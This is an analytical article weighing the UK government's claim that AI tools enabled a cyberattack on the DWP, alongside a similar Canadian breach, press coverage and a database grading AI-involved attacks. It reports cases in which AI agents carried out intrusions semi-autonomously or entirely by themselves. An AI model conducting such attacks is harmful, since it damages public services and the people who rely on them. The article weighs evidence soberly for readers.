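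In its reply to Davies, the DWP also wrote that it had acted after identifying "suspicious activity within our systems". Its statement on 28 November had described only an "attempt" to gain access, whereas "within" suggests that the intruder got in. This is weak evidence, because it rests on one word in an answer about something else, and activity on the computers that run a public website would also be "within" the department's systems.

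Greenwood's answers to Snowden and Davies do not mention AI, but neither MP had asked about it. Their questions also do not commit their parties to a view on whether Burnham was right. An MP could want to know what the attack cost and whether people received their money, whatever part they think AI played, if any.

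## How did security experts and the press respond?

In the first week, journalists questioned Burnham's claim that AI enabled the attack more than security specialists did. Few, if any, named independent experts publicly assessed whether the attackers had used AI, and ministers had given them little information to assess. News agencies were more interested in Burnham's warning about human control of AI. Some technology writers also connected the DWP attack with an intrusion that Canada's government announced the same day.

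### The missing experts

Before Burnham mentioned AI, David Knott, a former chief technology officer of the British government, told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 27 November that he had a "strong suspicion" the DWP incident was an attack. The department confirmed this the next day. The scale of the shutdown gave outsiders a reason to suspect an attack, but they couldn't tell from it whether AI was involved, because an offline website looks the same whatever tools the attacker used.

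Neither the Associated Press report on Burnham's testimony nor Martin's account, the most searching of the early ones, quoted an outside expert.

The shortage of evidence probably explains much of this. When Anthropic described the 2025 espionage campaign, it explained how the agents had worked and estimated how much of the work they had done, which gave researchers specific claims to dispute. Burnham cited only the "speed and nature" of the activity. Without a timeline, code sample or list of the intruder's commands, a careful specialist could say little more than that AI use was plausible.

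The people who had seen the evidence, including the DWP's own security staff and the government's investigators, were the least free to discuss it. An academic might know a great deal about earlier attacks but would not have the DWP's records. The experts' silence is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim.

On 1 December the NCSC wrote that progress in the most advanced AI models changes the risks for all organisations. But it was responding to the AI Security Institute's test on a simulated network, not to the DWP attack. The NCSC is also part of the government whose Prime Minister made the claim, and it was helping the DWP to investigate.

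### Old weaknesses and the AI label

Some commentators focused more on the weaknesses that let the attackers in than on the attackers' tools. On 1 December the news desk of KBY Technologies, a small technology company, advised IT staff to read the AI label as "a statement about speed, not about a new kind of attack". Its reasons were that Burnham had cited the speed of the activity and that Canada's government had said AI gave organisations "less time to respond". It concluded that the weaknesses were the same as before but defenders had less time to fix them.

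This advice is sensible, but it treats two kinds of speed as one. Burnham was describing how fast the intruder acted on the DWP's systems, which he treated as a sign of AI, while the Canadian government was describing how quickly attackers who use AI can find and exploit a weakness. An intruder could use AI to find a way in within minutes and then move slowly through the network, or search for months and then move very fast with an ordinary script. KBY Technologies acknowledged that its conclusion was only its own interpretation and that nobody had disclosed how the attackers got in.

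The Whip Line, an anonymous opinion newsletter, blamed poor practice and, "apparently", old government equipment. It asked why essential public services depended entirely on vulnerable computer systems. "Entirely" is an exaggeration, because jobcentres and phone lines stayed open and regular payments continued. But the concern is reasonable, because a claimant who cannot log in needs another way to reach the department, whether the cause is an AI agent, a human hacker or a power cut.

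The best support for this view came from the NCSC, which warned in early November, before the attack, that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that could find and exploit longstanding weaknesses. It called for urgent investment. The agency's staff see many attacks, so their judgement deserves more weight than an anonymous newsletter's. But the warning was about organisations in general, and the DWP's attackers may have used a flaw that nobody knew about.

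Blaming AI can make a preventable failure sound unavoidable, but questions about the DWP's own defences continued after Burnham's testimony. KBY Technologies, citing a report in The Register, said Helen Whately, the Conservative spokesperson on work and pensions, had pointed out that the department rated cyber security a high risk in its own annual report. According to the same report, McFadden said the government's chief information security officer would examine both the attack and the DWP's handling of it. That official should understand the technical evidence, but an auditor from outside the government might be more willing to criticise the department.

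### A public standard of evidence

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that collects published reports of attacks involving AI, provides a standard for judging Burnham's claim. Its compilers grade each case by the strength of the evidence. On 17 November, nine days before the DWP detected the attack, the site listed 289 cases since January 2023.

| Grade | What it requires | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | An AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI, with evidence such as an AI company's records or malware that contacts a model | 146 |
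| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as code that a model seems to have written | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim | 33 |

Burnham's statement meets half the requirement for "confirmed", because a government said the attackers had used AI, but the government published none of the evidence the grade also requires. The statement doesn't quite fit "strong" either, since Burnham mentioned activity rather than code or other traces. On the public evidence, "suspected" fits best. A compiler might reasonably choose a higher grade, on the grounds that a Prime Minister has access to better information than he can share.

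The grade could change quickly. If the NCSC said it had recovered code written by a model, the case would probably count as strong. If an AI company found the attacker's account, the case would count as confirmed.

The list also gives some idea of what the label usually covers. In 197 of the 289 cases, AI assisted a human attacker. In 67 it worked semi-autonomously, and in 25 it ran the attack by itself. AI had a larger role in more recent cases, working at least semi-autonomously in 79 of the 177 from 2026, compared with 13 of the 80 from 2025. These proportions may not hold for all attacks, because the site includes only attacks that somebody wrote about, and an attack by an autonomous agent is more likely to make the news than one in which a criminal asked a chatbot for help.

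Some of the gaps in Burnham's account are common among the 289 cases. Published reports name the AI model in only 119 of them, and only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers. The lack of any supporting evidence is more unusual, since the compilers graded 256 of the cases as confirmed or strong.

### What the press treated as the news

Burnham gave reporters two claims to cover on the same afternoon: that attackers had used AI against a government department, and that AI might advance beyond human control.

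The Press Association, which supplies news to many British outlets, led with the danger of AI doing more harm than good. *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* (Lynch and Corbett, 2026) put what Burnham had "also revealed" after that. The Welsh news site Nation.Cymru published the story at 3.20 pm, six minutes after Downing Street issued its release.

The Associated Press also gave the DWP little prominence. Its story, carried by ABC News as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), first mentions the DWP in the sixth paragraph. The rest is mostly about the prospects for an international agreement. It reports that the American counterpart of the AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. It also quotes a September post by President Trump, who wrote that the only "guardrails"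 AI needed were a strong and smart president.

This order was reasonable for an international agency, since the attack had already been in the news for three days and the proposed G20 agreement would affect readers in many countries. But the Associated Press wrote that Burnham "disclosed" that the attack was "enabled using AI tools". Reporters normally use "disclosed" for facts, and the quotation leaves out the words "does indicate", which came just before it in his testimony. The story therefore presented an inference as an established fact, and had little room to examine it.

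The Guardian's report gave the claim more prominence, judging by Bot Mutiny's summary of it. The summary starts with Burnham's statement that AI had enabled the attack and gives his reason for thinking so. It also notes that investigators had not said who was responsible or how much damage the attack had done.

The BBC covered practical matters such as the extra staff on the DWP's phone lines and the return of Universal Credit. It also interviewed Narayan, the AI minister, on 2 December, two days after Burnham spoke. He said it was not known whether a foreign state was behind the attack.

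Martin's article was more sceptical than most, although it appeared in The Record, a news site owned by Recorded Future, which sells information about cyber threats and benefits when people worry about new kinds of attack. Besides comparing the government's different wordings, he wrote that it was unclear how Burnham's "urgent investigation" differed from what normally happens after an attack on the government. He also reported that ministers had repeatedly delayed the National Cyber Action Plan.

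Martin published the next day, so he had time to compare Burnham's words with the Downing Street release, whereas the agencies' reporters had less than an hour. His specialism probably mattered too, because other technology writers who published on 1 December examined the claim less closely. Constantin mentioned the AI tools in her headline but the "tipping point" in the line beneath it. Woollacott wrote mainly about human control and mentioned the attack as background, calling it "AI-fuelled" without attributing the description to Burnham.

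Woollacott wrote that Burnham gave his warning "in the wake of" the attack, and Barker used the same phrase the next day in an article about AI regulation. The timing is accurate, but the phrase can suggest that the attack prompted the warning, which Burnham based mainly on the AI Security Institute's letter.

### Canada's similar claim

On 30 November Canada's foreign minister, Anita Anand, announced a breach of New Export Controls Online (NEXCOL), a government website that companies use to apply for permits to export military and strategic goods. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026), her department learned of the breach on 25 November, the day before the DWP detected its attack. The department took the service offline and restored it on 28 November.

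Anand stated the breach as a fact but was more tentative about AI. She said officials had found the breach after detecting unauthorised activity on government networks, and that this wider activity "appears" to involve AI-enabled tools. The same attackers may well have broken into NEXCOL, but she did not say outright that they used AI to do so.

Some reports blurred this distinction. *AI-assisted cyberattack appears to have breached Canada’s military export system, government says* (Nichols, 2026) presented the breach, rather than the use of AI, as uncertain. *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (Markovic, 2026) stated the use of AI as fact in its headline, although its summary called the AI activity "suspected".

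ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Got Into Canada’s Military Export Permit System* (2026) lists the unauthorised access to NEXCOL as confirmed but the evidence for AI as unknown, because neither of the Canadian government's two statements explained it. One of those statements, from the federal chief information officer's office, said the wider activity had lasted several weeks.

It is also uncertain what the attackers took. Global Rift's 2026 blog post *Black October Comes to Ottawa* puts the loss at at least 125,000 files. The government had not confirmed any theft when ThreatRoundup wrote on 1 December. Anand had told officials to contact "impacted users", which suggests that the breach affected some people's information, but this might also have been a precaution.

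Several writers linked the British and Canadian cases. KBY Technologies compared them in detail and found that both governments had said attackers used AI but had published no technical evidence. It also cited The Register's observation that neither government had named the tools, nor had the European Commission after its own attack. ThreatRoundup mentioned each case in its article on the other. These comparisons concern the governments' statements and contain no evidence that the same people attacked both countries.

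The timing suggests a connection but is not strong evidence of one. Britain and Canada detected intrusions a day apart and blamed AI on the same afternoon. But large governments face attacks constantly, and if AI-assisted attacks were rising as fast as Burnham said, two such cases in one week would not be surprising. The two countries are also close intelligence partners and may have discussed what to say, which could explain why they made their announcements on the same day.

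Because of that partnership, the Canadian claim may not be independent support for Burnham's. If Canadian officials identified AI use from their own evidence, his claim is somewhat more plausible, because attackers were using such tools against a similar government in the same period. But if both governments relied on the same analysis, an error in it would affect both claims.

In October the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned that attackers were still choosing their targets themselves but using AI to connect the stages of an attack and repeat them against many targets, ThreatRoundup reported. If the DWP attack followed this pattern, a person chose the department and AI then carried out much of the attack, which would fit McFadden's description of a deliberate attack enabled by AI tools.

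Canadian investigators may have more evidence because they had several weeks of activity to examine, while the DWP disconnected its systems soon after noticing the intruder. If the same attackers targeted both governments, Canada's records could help show what AI did at the DWP.
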